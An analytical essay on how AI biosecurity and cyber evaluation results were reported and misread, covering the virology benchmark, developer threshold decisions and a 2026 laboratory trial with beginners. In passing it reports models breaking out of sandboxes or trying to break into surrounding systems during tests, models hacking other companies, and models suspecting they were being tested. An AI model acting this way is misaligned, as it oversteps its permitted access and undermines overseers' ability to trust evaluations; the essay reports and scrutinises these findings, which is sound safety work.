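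Hendrycks and Hiscott reasonably take all four results as evidence that models now perform near or above expert level. But the two protocol tests also cover practical laboratory problems, and the models scored slightly below experts on them. Someone who had read only about ProtocolQA would have told a minister that AI was about as good as an expert.

The answer key for each question represents the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio concluded that individual experts are worse than it had expected at identifying this consensus and that models are surprisingly good at it, perhaps because their training data contain writing by hundreds of specialists. It calls this "the wisdom of the crowd". If that explanation is right, a fair comparison would be between o3 and a group of virologists who could confer, which SecureBio did not test. Some of the keys may also be wrong or too narrow, in which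 case an expert with a defensible answer would be marked wrong. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key, and asked how to measure progress once expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard.

### Why troubleshooting might matter more than textbook knowledge

The VCT's developers had a good reason to ask about failed experiments. Most earlier tests covered facts, which an attacker could look up anyway. SecureBio argues that laboratory work more often stalls on problems whose solutions people share in conversation but seldom write down. Seth Donoughe, a research scientist at SecureBio, told TIME magazine that a lack of the right expertise was a major reason some past attempts to make biological weapons had failed. If so, an adviser who recognises what has gone wrong could help an attacker more than another textbook would.

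One objection is that a beginner would not get far enough to ask such questions. SecureBio partly accepts this, but replies that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can bring people to the point where they get stuck. This is plausible, but the VCT does not test it. Experts wrote the questions and knew which details of a failed experiment to mention, and a beginner might leave out an important one. A beginner may also lack the manual skill to follow good advice. SecureBio pointed out that the test does not measure hazardousness, and said that it and others would study whether AI improves results in actual laboratories.

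Hendrycks and Hiscott went much further, writing that publicly available models "increase biorisk by orders of magnitude" because skills once limited to a few hundred top virologists were now open to hundreds of millions of people. Their argument assumes that access to a model is equivalent to having a virologist's skills, that the wider public is about as likely as virologists to want a pandemic, and that materials and equipment would not hold most people back. The increase in risk could be large even if these assumptions are only partly true, but nobody can work out its size from a score on written questions. The same article includes two claims that are much easier to defend: the test is "a reasonable proxy" for useful virological ability, and, as Hendrycks and Hiscott concede, a freely available model could not yet make and release a lethal virus for an unskilled user.

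It is also unclear what level of performance should worry a government. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety claims, observed that OpenAI had reported o3 matching or beating the expert baseline on three biology tests. OpenAI did not explain why it concluded that o3 nevertheless lacked dangerous abilities. An expert baseline is a natural reference point for "very good at virology", but nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous when it reaches that level. The danger could begin well below expert level, since a beginner may need only competent advice, or it could depend mostly on factors the test doesn't measure.

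### From written questions to "in the lab"

The organisations that made the test were the first to restate its results. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52* reported that the results "suggest that AI has surpassed human experts in practical virology knowledge". "Suggest" and "knowledge" are sensible choices, but the sentence generalises from one set of hard questions to a whole field.

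TIME was the first to report the results, in an article by Chow headlined *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, although neither the models nor the virologists had done any laboratory work for the test. Chow reported the scores correctly and described the questions, but also wrote that the models were better at "problem-solving in wet labs". eWeek wrote that AI had outperformed virologists "in specialized laboratory tasks". Most readers would picture someone handling samples. An entry in the OECD's online monitor of AI incidents, *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025), used the word "tests" in its summary but not in its title. AI generated that summary, and the OECD warns that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views.

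In December 2025, Jassi Pannu, a doctor and biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, brought the claim to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. In her written testimony, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (2025), she described the VCT as a benchmark of virology knowledge which shows that "some LLMs now outperform expert virologists". She added that models did not yet outperform experts on another difficult exam, which covers more than 100 disciplines. This is a fair summary for a hearing, because she named the test, described its subject as knowledge and limited the claim to "some" models. Its weak point is that the clause about outperforming virologists, if quoted alone, omits the benchmark and becomes a general statement about who is better at virology.

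The June 2026 letter was worded more carefully. Its signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asked Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. In the letter, published as the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), they wrote that AI systems "outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about highly technical laboratory procedures", and that this was true in the virologists' own fields. The letter does not name the VCT, but the description fits it closely. The words "on questions about" make clear that the comparison was an exam. In the next sentence, the signatories called the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed". The range of signatories may have contributed to this care, since they included both AI executives and Sayash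 Kapoor, a co-author of *AI Snake Oil*.

Others who restated the letter's claim changed it in different ways. Christine Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative and signed the letter, wrote that AI outperforms "many PhD-level virologists" on questions about laboratory skills. "Many" is closer to the data than the letter's own wording, which could be taken to mean all of them. Quartz (2026) weakened the claim by reporting that AI could "match" the virologists. The Decoder's headline, *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, presented the comparison with experts as a finding about beginners, whom the VCT had not studied. According to the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2026) report in Fortune, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, the executives warned that AI "is making it too easy to design and create bioweapons". They had written of "a real possibility"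 that knowledge barriers would erode in future.

Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to the White House science office that month and quoted the signatories' "real possibility" passage accurately. He added his own claim that AI "is now capable of developing synthetic nucleic acid", which could be misused to produce chemical and biological compounds of concern. The signatories had written that people can order synthetic DNA from companies, which could check the orders. In a press release, *Sen. Ossoff Raising Concerns About Bioterrorism & Biosafety Associated with Artificial Intelligence*, his office attributed to the signatories a concern about "chemical and biological weapons", although their letter mentions only biological ones.

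These changes probably did little harm to the case for screening. The signatories wrote that this case did not depend on any particular view of AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, a briefing for members of Congress, quotes their request for mandatory screening, and the White House released a national screening policy on 5 November 2026. The wording would matter much more if Congress were deciding whether to restrict a particular model, because the case for a restriction would depend on what the model enables people to do.

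### Newer models and a trial with beginners

SecureBio released a revised version of the VCT in July 2026, with 279 questions. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 open-weight models on the 107 questions that need no image. GLM-5.2 had the highest score, at 56.4%. Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 52%, and Kimi K3 scored 50.5%. Experts had averaged 21.1% on the text-only questions. The models had no tools, whereas the experts in the original baseline could search the web.

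The difference between o3's 43.8% and the 56.4% score is not a valid measure of progress, because the questions are different and o3's score included questions with images. However, several open-weight models now score more than twice the expert average. On another SecureBio test, about human pathogens, all 13 models beat the expert reference score of 31%, scoring between 48.3% and 61%. When every model beats the baseline, the claim that a model "outperforms experts" no longer helps officials distinguish between models.

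Reflection also ran a small trial that bears on what such scores mean for beginners. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and a specialist marked the plans. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, even though both models had far outscored the experts on the VCT. Either the beginners could not draw out what the models knew, or that knowledge was not what the task required, or refusals got in the way. (In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biological requests.)

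The trial is too small to justify Reflection's restatement that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". It also had no group without a model, so it could not measure uplift over the internet. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined marks. That person may have been unusually able or lucky. But if the worry is that a few people among millions might succeed, a median of zero is little reassurance, and one good result in ten deserves a closer look.

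### Rankings in hacking competitions

Claims that AI ranks in the top few per cent of human hackers raise the same questions about who the humans were. Developers often test models on capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises in which the solver exploits a planted weakness to find a hidden string. A score on these tasks is hard to interpret on its own. Stein-Perlman notes that OpenAI's Deep Research solved 70% of a set of professional-level tasks, but that OpenAI did not say what score would indicate danger. Entering a model in a public competition is a cheap way to compare it with humans, often far more of them than a baseline study could afford to recruit.

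Anyone can enter many of these events, so an AI agent's percentile depends on which teams are counted. If 1,000 teams register for a contest and the agent finishes 50th, "top 5% of human teams" fairly describes its rank among everyone who signed up. If only 500 teams solved any exercise, the agent was in the top 10% of those that made a serious start. And if 60 of the teams were professionals and 45 of them finished above the agent, it lost to three-quarters of the professionals. All three statements describe the same result, but newspapers are likely to report the first.

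Rank also depends on how long and how fast each entrant works. In a 48-hour contest, a student team may work for only one evening, while the agent can run throughout and attempt several exercises at once. If many teams solve every exercise, the organisers have to separate them by speed, so an agent's high rank partly reflects how fast it is. If ten agents enter and their developers announce only the best rank, that rank is partly due to luck.

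A useful report of such a contest would give the number of teams that actually competed, their experience, the hours they spent, the rule for breaking ties and the results of every AI entrant. Even then, the ranking would be based on exercises whose designers planted a weakness to be found, and a company's real network may not have one.

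## "Cannot rule out": how developers' threshold decisions were read

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework require stronger safeguards for a model that reaches a capability threshold. In 2025 and 2026, several models did too well on tests for their developers to say with confidence that the models were below a threshold. The companies added safeguards without waiting to establish whether the models had reached one, but many readers of their statements drew a firm conclusion of their own.

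### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter standard than it had applied to any earlier model. A model reaches the relevant threshold when it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

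Anthropic did not claim that Opus 4 could do this. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it wrote that Opus 4 had clearly outperformed Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, and that as a result "we could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". Opus 4 had done better on tasks about acquiring viruses, used tools more effectively and behaved more worryingly in sessions with expert red-teamers. Some outside testers reported that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the technical report on the model, also covers uplift trials on acquiring biological weapons, which bear most directly on the threshold because they measure how much the model helps people. Anthropic's announcement of the decision gave no test scores, so someone who read only the announcement could not tell how large the improvement was.

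According to the announcement, Anthropic's policy requires the higher standard if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below it. Sonnet 3.7 had been far enough below the threshold. Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 when it released the model, and said it might remove the new protections if they turned out to be unnecessary.

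The decision is weaker evidence about Opus 4 than it appears. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model ASL-3 safeguards even if it had not yet established that the model needed them, partly to gain practice with them. So Opus 4 would probably have had these safeguards even if its scores had been somewhat lower.

The main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that monitor requests and answers and block those relevant to biological weapons. Anthropic disclosed in an August 2026 risk report that for their first eleven months the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, most of the press coverage led with a different part of that report.

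Press coverage of the original decision was more accurate. The headline of TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic* describes what the company did and leaves open what the model could do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told the magazine that "we're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky", only that it was close enough that the company could not rule out the risk.

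Anthropic later restated its finding slightly more strongly on a page about its red-teaming work. In May 2025, it had been unable to rule out the *need* for a standard that models just below the threshold also need. On the later page, it wrote that it "could no longer confidently rule out the ability" of its most advanced model to help people with basic scientific training.

Anthropic was firmer about the next level up, announcing that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objected that the company's policy did not publicly define ASL-4, although Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define it by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work. If the objection is right, outsiders could not check the only part of the decision that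 ruled out a danger.

### OpenAI's "High" rating for ChatGPT agent

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry, a level it defines as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that "we do not have definitive evidence" of this ability and that OpenAI had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

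The test results pointed in different directions.

| Test | ChatGPT agent's result | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (350 questions) | Above the human average, but no higher than earlier models | 40% on average |
| Laboratory protocols (108 open questions) | Best of the models, but below the median expert | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the experts' consensus |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | Above a high-scoring expert, but below the consensus | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, 80% for the consensus |

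The virology result could not have settled whether the agent should be rated High, because GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI had not rated High, also beat the human average. The clearest sign of progress came from SecureBio's test of ten very hard research questions, of a kind that OpenAI's o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could help users substantially, especially graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. These people have more training than the "novice" in OpenAI's threshold. A less experienced user would still need practical skills and judgment, and some of the model's errors could set even a semi-experienced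 person back by months.

OpenAI rated this model High because its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of that rating, and it reasoned that a series of minor increases could together move a model past the threshold. This approach avoids judging each model only against the last one, but it also means that no single test result explains why this model was rated High and its predecessor was not.

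The press mostly reported that ChatGPT Agent had the ability to aid bioweapon development. In Fortune's *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development*, Nolan (2025) wrote that the High rating meant the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, presenting OpenAI's definition of High as a finding about the model. Later in the article, she quoted Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who wrote that "we can't say for sure" that the model could enable a novice to cause severe harm. Barak also called the risk "very real", so the stronger reading came partly from OpenAI's own staff. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) was more cautious in its first sentence than in its headline, saying only that the model "might" raise the risk.

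A stranger change appears in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk*. OpenAI had said that it lacked definitive evidence of an *ability*. IBTimes UK instead reported no direct evidence that the model "has enabled" severe harm, which concerns past events, and said that testing "revealed" it could help non-experts do harmful things. A reader would conclude that the ability was certain and that nobody had used it yet. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for choosing the High rating "even without definitive evidence of risk". This makes clear that the rating was a precaution, a point the other versions had mostly lost.

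The following month, OpenAI used almost the same sentence for GPT-5. An official comparing the two documents could not tell from that sentence whether the evidence had strengthened, weakened or stayed the same.

### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" for its GPT-6 Astra model. Critical is the level above High. A model reaches it if it can either find and exploit zero-day flaws (those the software's makers do not yet know about) in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

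The post refers to significant advances on internal evaluations and to expert assessments, but gives no scores. According to the post, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, isolated its test environments and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent. The company also said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model.

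The opening sentence of Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the finding correctly but calls it "a designation", although OpenAI had not yet designated Astra as Critical. SiliconANGLE wrote that Astra "may qualify", which is a fair summary. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay the release. That comment is about the delay, so an official who relied on it alone would know that OpenAI was worried but not how strong its evidence was.

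A press article on the finding, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), appeared on the website of Representative Ted Lieu, who was promoting a bill to require AI companies to be able to shut down their models. The article kept the phrase "could not rule out" and explained what Critical meant. It also quoted Lieu's argument for the bill. He had made that argument the day before OpenAI's announcement and based it on models that had already hacked other companies. Those incidents support the bill better than the Astra finding does, because they actually happened.

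OpenAI's own wording gradually became firmer. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it wrote that "we now believe Astra meets" the threshold.

By then, Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recent ones in V8, the engine that runs code from web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and used two previously unknown flaws while doing it. In assessments led by experts, Astra also found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

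This is strong evidence of ability, though OpenAI still had to judge whether results on a browser and an operating system amounted to "many" critical systems. Its plain-language version of the threshold was also a little looser than the original. It replaced "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step", which would allow a person to guide some steps, and described the systems as "well-protected" instead of "critical".

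ThaiCERT's *Preparing for Impact* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, announced that OpenAI "confirms" that Astra can find zero-day flaws automatically. That would have been wrong in August but was a reasonable headline after 1 September, though it left out OpenAI's condition that the model needs the right tools and access. When Astra came out on 3 September, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities, so many organisations reading the notice were not dealing with the configuration behind the published V8 results.

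### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

By 2026 Anthropic had split its question about chemical and biological weapons in two. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's documents, CB-1 is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and then use them. CB-2 concerns new weapons. The notes record CB-1 as "likely crossed" by Claude Mythos Preview because the model could give specific, usable information that would save even experts substantial time.

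For later models, Anthropic described a decision instead of a probability. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, it wrote that "we treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities" but not CB-2. It then deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same basis, with the same protections as Opus 5. Treating a model as having CB-1 capabilities commits Anthropic to safeguards, but not to the claim that a beginner could succeed. The CB-2 judgment is a claim that an ability is absent or at least insufficient, so it needs stronger evidence.

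That claim also depends on how Anthropic defines the threshold. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, records a change in the definition. The earlier version focused on help to moderately resourced teams with expert support. A model now meets the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that greatly helps a competent team without replacing its best scientist would seem to meet only the old definition.

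In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but added that this was much less clear than for earlier models and that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. An official told only that "Anthropic's model is below the threshold for new biological weapons" would have an accurate summary of the threshold decision but would miss a serious warning.

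In October, Anthropic described its models' abilities to investors without mentioning either threshold. *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the registration statement for the company's share offering, according to which its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that "could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors" seeking such weapons. "Have demonstrated" is firmer than "we treat the model as having", and the sentence doesn't distinguish known weapons from new ones or beginners from experts. A company selling shares has legal reasons to describe its risks broadly, so the filing is a poor guide to what the tests found. Sputnik's headline broadened the claim further, from Anthropic's most capable models to "AI".

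The safeguards reflected the distinction more closely than the filing did. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, both with the same underlying model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that the widely available Fable blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, while organisations can apply to use Mythos after verification.

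### What a precautionary finding tells an official

Researchers usually assume there is no effect until the evidence shows one. Anthropic's rule for Opus 4 reverses this burden of proof by requiring safeguards until the evidence shows the model is far enough below the threshold. The inconclusive result for GPT-4 in OpenAI's 2024 study reassured some readers. Under a rule like Anthropic's, the same result would be a reason to add protections, because the test could have missed a dangerous effect.

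A simple calculation shows why a developer might add safeguards against an ability it thinks a model probably lacks. Suppose the developer puts the chance that the model has reached a threshold at 20%. Adding safeguards would mean a loss of 1 unit, counting delay, money and refusals of harmless requests. Releasing a dangerous model without them would mean a loss of 10 units. The expected loss without safeguards is 0.2 × 10 = 2 units, twice the loss from adding them, so the developer should add them.

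In this example, safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance exceeds 10%. Someone who learns only that the developer added them can infer that its estimate was above 10%. They have no reason to think the estimate was above 50%, but Nolan's headline implied that it was.

"No definitive evidence" can lead readers to make the opposite mistake. A hurried reader may drop "definitive", and an official might then ask why the company is blocking legitimate research. "Cannot rule out" can describe the same results, but it emphasizes the failure to show that a capability is absent rather than the failure to show that it is present. A company's choice between the two phrases may therefore affect how worried people are.

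"Cannot rule out" is an informative finding, though officials may take it to mean only that the company does not know, which is literally true. Anthropic had been able to place Sonnet 3.7 well below its threshold but could not do the same for Opus 4, which showed how far the models had advanced. In Astra's case, the uncertainty lasted 25 days and ended with the conclusion that the threshold had been reached. The phrase's weakness is that it covers too wide a range of probabilities. A developer could use it at 11% or at 60%, and an official deciding how urgently to act would want to know which.

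### How many failures would rule an ability out

Ruling out an ability is hard even in the simplest case. Suppose an evaluator gives a model *n* independent attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

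*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper limit on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Ten straight failures are compatible with a model that succeeds one time in four. One success in 50 attempts, rather than none, raises the upper limit on the success rate from 5.8% to about 9.1%.

Whether a success rate is low enough depends on how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A rate that looks negligible in a report could therefore be dangerous if the attacker can recognise which attempt succeeded.

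In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat showing that a capability is absent as a one-sided test. The evaluator chooses a maximum acceptable success rate, assumes that the model exceeds it, and looks for enough evidence to reject that assumption. They applied the method to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that a capability was absent had too little statistical power to support the policy claims attached to them.

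Even a model whose true success rate is below the acceptable limit will often fail such a test. If the limit is 1% and the true rate is 0.5%, the model has only a 22% chance of producing no successes in 299 attempts (0.995²⁹⁹). In the other 78% of cases, the evaluator could not rule out a rate of 1%. Running more attempts and allowing a few successes would make the right answer more likely. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a sequential version, in which the evaluator checks the evidence during testing and stops once it is strong enough. When the ability is absent, this reduces the number of attempts by up to 40% on average.

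They also correct for testing several abilities at once. One of their methods is the Bonferroni correction, which made it harder to conclude that GPT-4 helped in OpenAI's 2024 study. Here the claim under test is that an ability is absent, so the correction makes it harder to clear a model. An evaluator clearing a model of ten abilities, each at a limit of 1%, would need 528 failures in a row for each one instead of 299.

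Real tests rarely fit these assumptions. Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent evidence about other tasks. If a model fails all 30 attempts at each of ten tasks, the evaluator has 300 failures. But if the model cannot do those ten tasks and could do others, the result is closer to ten observations than to 300, and the upper limit is nearer 26% than 1%. OpenAI acknowledged a related problem in the ChatGPT agent system card. It calculated confidence intervals by resampling the model's attempts at each problem, which captures random variation between attempts but not all the variation between problems. When every attempt fails, every resample contains only failures, so the method gives an interval from 0% to 0%.

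The tested model also has to be the one that people will use, working normally. ChatGPT agent apparently changed while SecureBio was testing it. It began to answer after one short step of reasoning instead of searching and running code, and it scored below o3 on some questions. Failures from that period may reflect the product's settings more than the model's knowledge. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were in a test, and according to Help Net Security, Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. Weak elicitation is another reason why a model that fails a test may still succeed in an attacker's hands.

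For biological weapons, evaluators may not even be able to start the calculation, because neither Anthropic's definition of CB-1 nor OpenAI's definition of High includes a success rate to test against. An evaluator can count successful exploits, but "significantly assist" describes how much a person is helped.

The same arithmetic applies to reassuring claims about how a model behaves. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reported that Astra never tried to break into surrounding systems in tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of them. It did not give the number of tests, but if there were 50, Astra's true rate under those conditions could still be as high as 5.8%. A week later, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026): "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

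### Stein-Perlman's criticism of developers' reports

In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman criticized Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as OpenAI, for often not explaining how they get from scores to conclusions. DeepMind had concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous CBRN abilities because the model did not "consistently or completely" enable progress through the hardest stages. The company published results from six multiple-choice tests, but it gave no human comparison and did not say what score would have changed its conclusion.

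Anthropic's decisions on its Claude 4 models in May 2025 drew similar criticism. It applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 but placed the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 below the threshold, and repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. Stein-Perlman pointed out that Sonnet 4 could be weaker than Opus 4 and still be above the threshold. He also called the cut-off for Anthropic's uplift trial "absurd". He noticed that Anthropic had earlier stopped treating one biology benchmark as valid for ruling out danger, because models already scored too well on it, but did not repeat this in its report on the Claude 4 models.

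In the comments, one reader defended high cut-offs, arguing that tests leave out much of what makes real work difficult, such as keeping track of a long project. That is a fair reason to doubt that a high score means danger, but it does not answer the main complaint, because a company with this view could say so and state what score would concern it.

Developers have since addressed part of the criticism. In the ChatGPT agent system card, OpenAI gave its reason for the High rating and compared several scores with those of experts, but it still did not say which results would have led to a lower rating. Stein-Perlman objected in a follow-up, *ChatGPT Agent* (2025), that OpenAI had not said whether it claimed to have the security controls required for a High model, and that the standard for those controls was too vague for outsiders to disprove such a claim. *Path to Astra* is clearer because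 OpenAI stated the threshold and described results that bear directly on it.

According to *Section 2* of the notes on Anthropic's documents, the company's February 2026 policy puts less weight on ruling abilities in or out and more on overall assessments of risk. This better reflects what tests can establish, especially as Mythos Preview had reached the top of the scale on many of them. But an overall judgment is harder for outsiders to dispute than a score and a cut-off.

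After the Astra results, OpenAI paused some of its own work on the model within a day of deciding that it could not rule out Critical abilities. The pause is evidence against Stein-Perlman's view, which doubted that evaluation results would have much effect on what companies did.

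## The 2026 laboratory trial and the difference between capability and risk

Most of the tests behind the biological threshold decisions of 2025 and 2026 used written questions or plans. There was little evidence on whether models help people with the physical work until February 2026, when *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest laboratory trial so far. In the trial, 5.2% of beginners with AI models completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The paper also estimates that models make a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. Its abstract could therefore be quoted selectively to support either "AI doesn't help" or "AI helps a lot".

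### Eight weeks without instructions

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates from the Boston area, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests, so refusals are a less likely explanation for the result than they were in RAND's 2024 study.

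Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The five tasks were accurate pipetting, growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. Together they imitate the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the researchers used unconnected materials that posed little danger. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

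Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome, the share of people who completed all three middle tasks (cells, DNA and virus). This ruled out the kind of dispute over which measure was the main one that followed OpenAI's 2024 study.

### Four people against five

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three middle tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.76 |
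| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 0.33 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.06 |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.75 |
| Producing a virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 0.29 |

(Some of these rates are calculated from the differences and ratios in the paper.)

The first row compares 4 of 77 people with a model to 5 of 76 without one. If one more person with a model had finished, the rates would have been 6.5% and 6.6%. With two more, the model group would have been ahead. If the models made no difference and the same nine people would have finished anyway, at least four of them would be in the model group by chance about 76% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut completion by about three-quarters or multiplied it by about two and a half.

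The researchers planned the trial expecting many more people to finish, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the 6.6% completion rate seen in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

In a separate survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, a gain of 15 percentage points and a ratio of 2.25. The trial contradicts the predicted gain, since its interval for the difference stops at about 7 points, mostly because the work was harder than they had thought. It does not contradict the predicted ratio, which falls within the trial's interval.

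Measures of partial progress were more favourable to the models. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the model group. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the difference in success at growing cells was statistically significant (p = 0.025). That result deserves some caution because leaving people out after random assignment can make the groups less comparable, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks.

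The estimate of 1.4 comes from a statistical model that combines the results of all five tasks. The researchers designed this analysis post hoc, after seeing how few people had finished. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated ratio is 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions hold. For the three middle tasks together, the observed ratio was 0.79, but the model's estimate is 1.32 because the better results on other tasks influence it. Combining results this way is sensible when only nine people finished, but it works only if the AI models' effects on different tasks are related.

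### "No help", "40% more help" and a true version

It would be false to summarize the trial as "AI gives beginners no help in the laboratory." A comparison of four people with five can't prove that there is no effect, and the summary leaves out the evidence on partial progress.

"AI gives beginners 40% more help" is also false, because 1.42 is a ratio of success rates on a typical task, not an amount of help. The interval also includes a 26% reduction. Even if the true ratio were 1.42 for the three tasks together, completion would rise only from 6.6% to about 9.3%, which is less than most people would expect from "40% more".

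An accurate summary for policymakers could read: "In a 2025 trial, 4 of 77 beginners with leading AI models and 5 of 76 with only the internet completed three laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Too few people finished to show whether the models helped, though those with models tended to get further."

In their abstract, Hong and colleagues write that the models "did not substantially increase" completion but were associated with "a modest performance benefit". The first phrase accurately describes what happened in the trial, but many readers will take it as a finding about what the models can do, and a 2.6-fold increase would be substantial. The researchers write later that the low number of successes limits how informative the result is, which they should have said in the abstract. They also write that access to models "did improve" cell culture, which is too firm for a p-value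 of 0.059 among all assigned participants. Officials should see their warning against using the trial as an estimate of worst-case risk.

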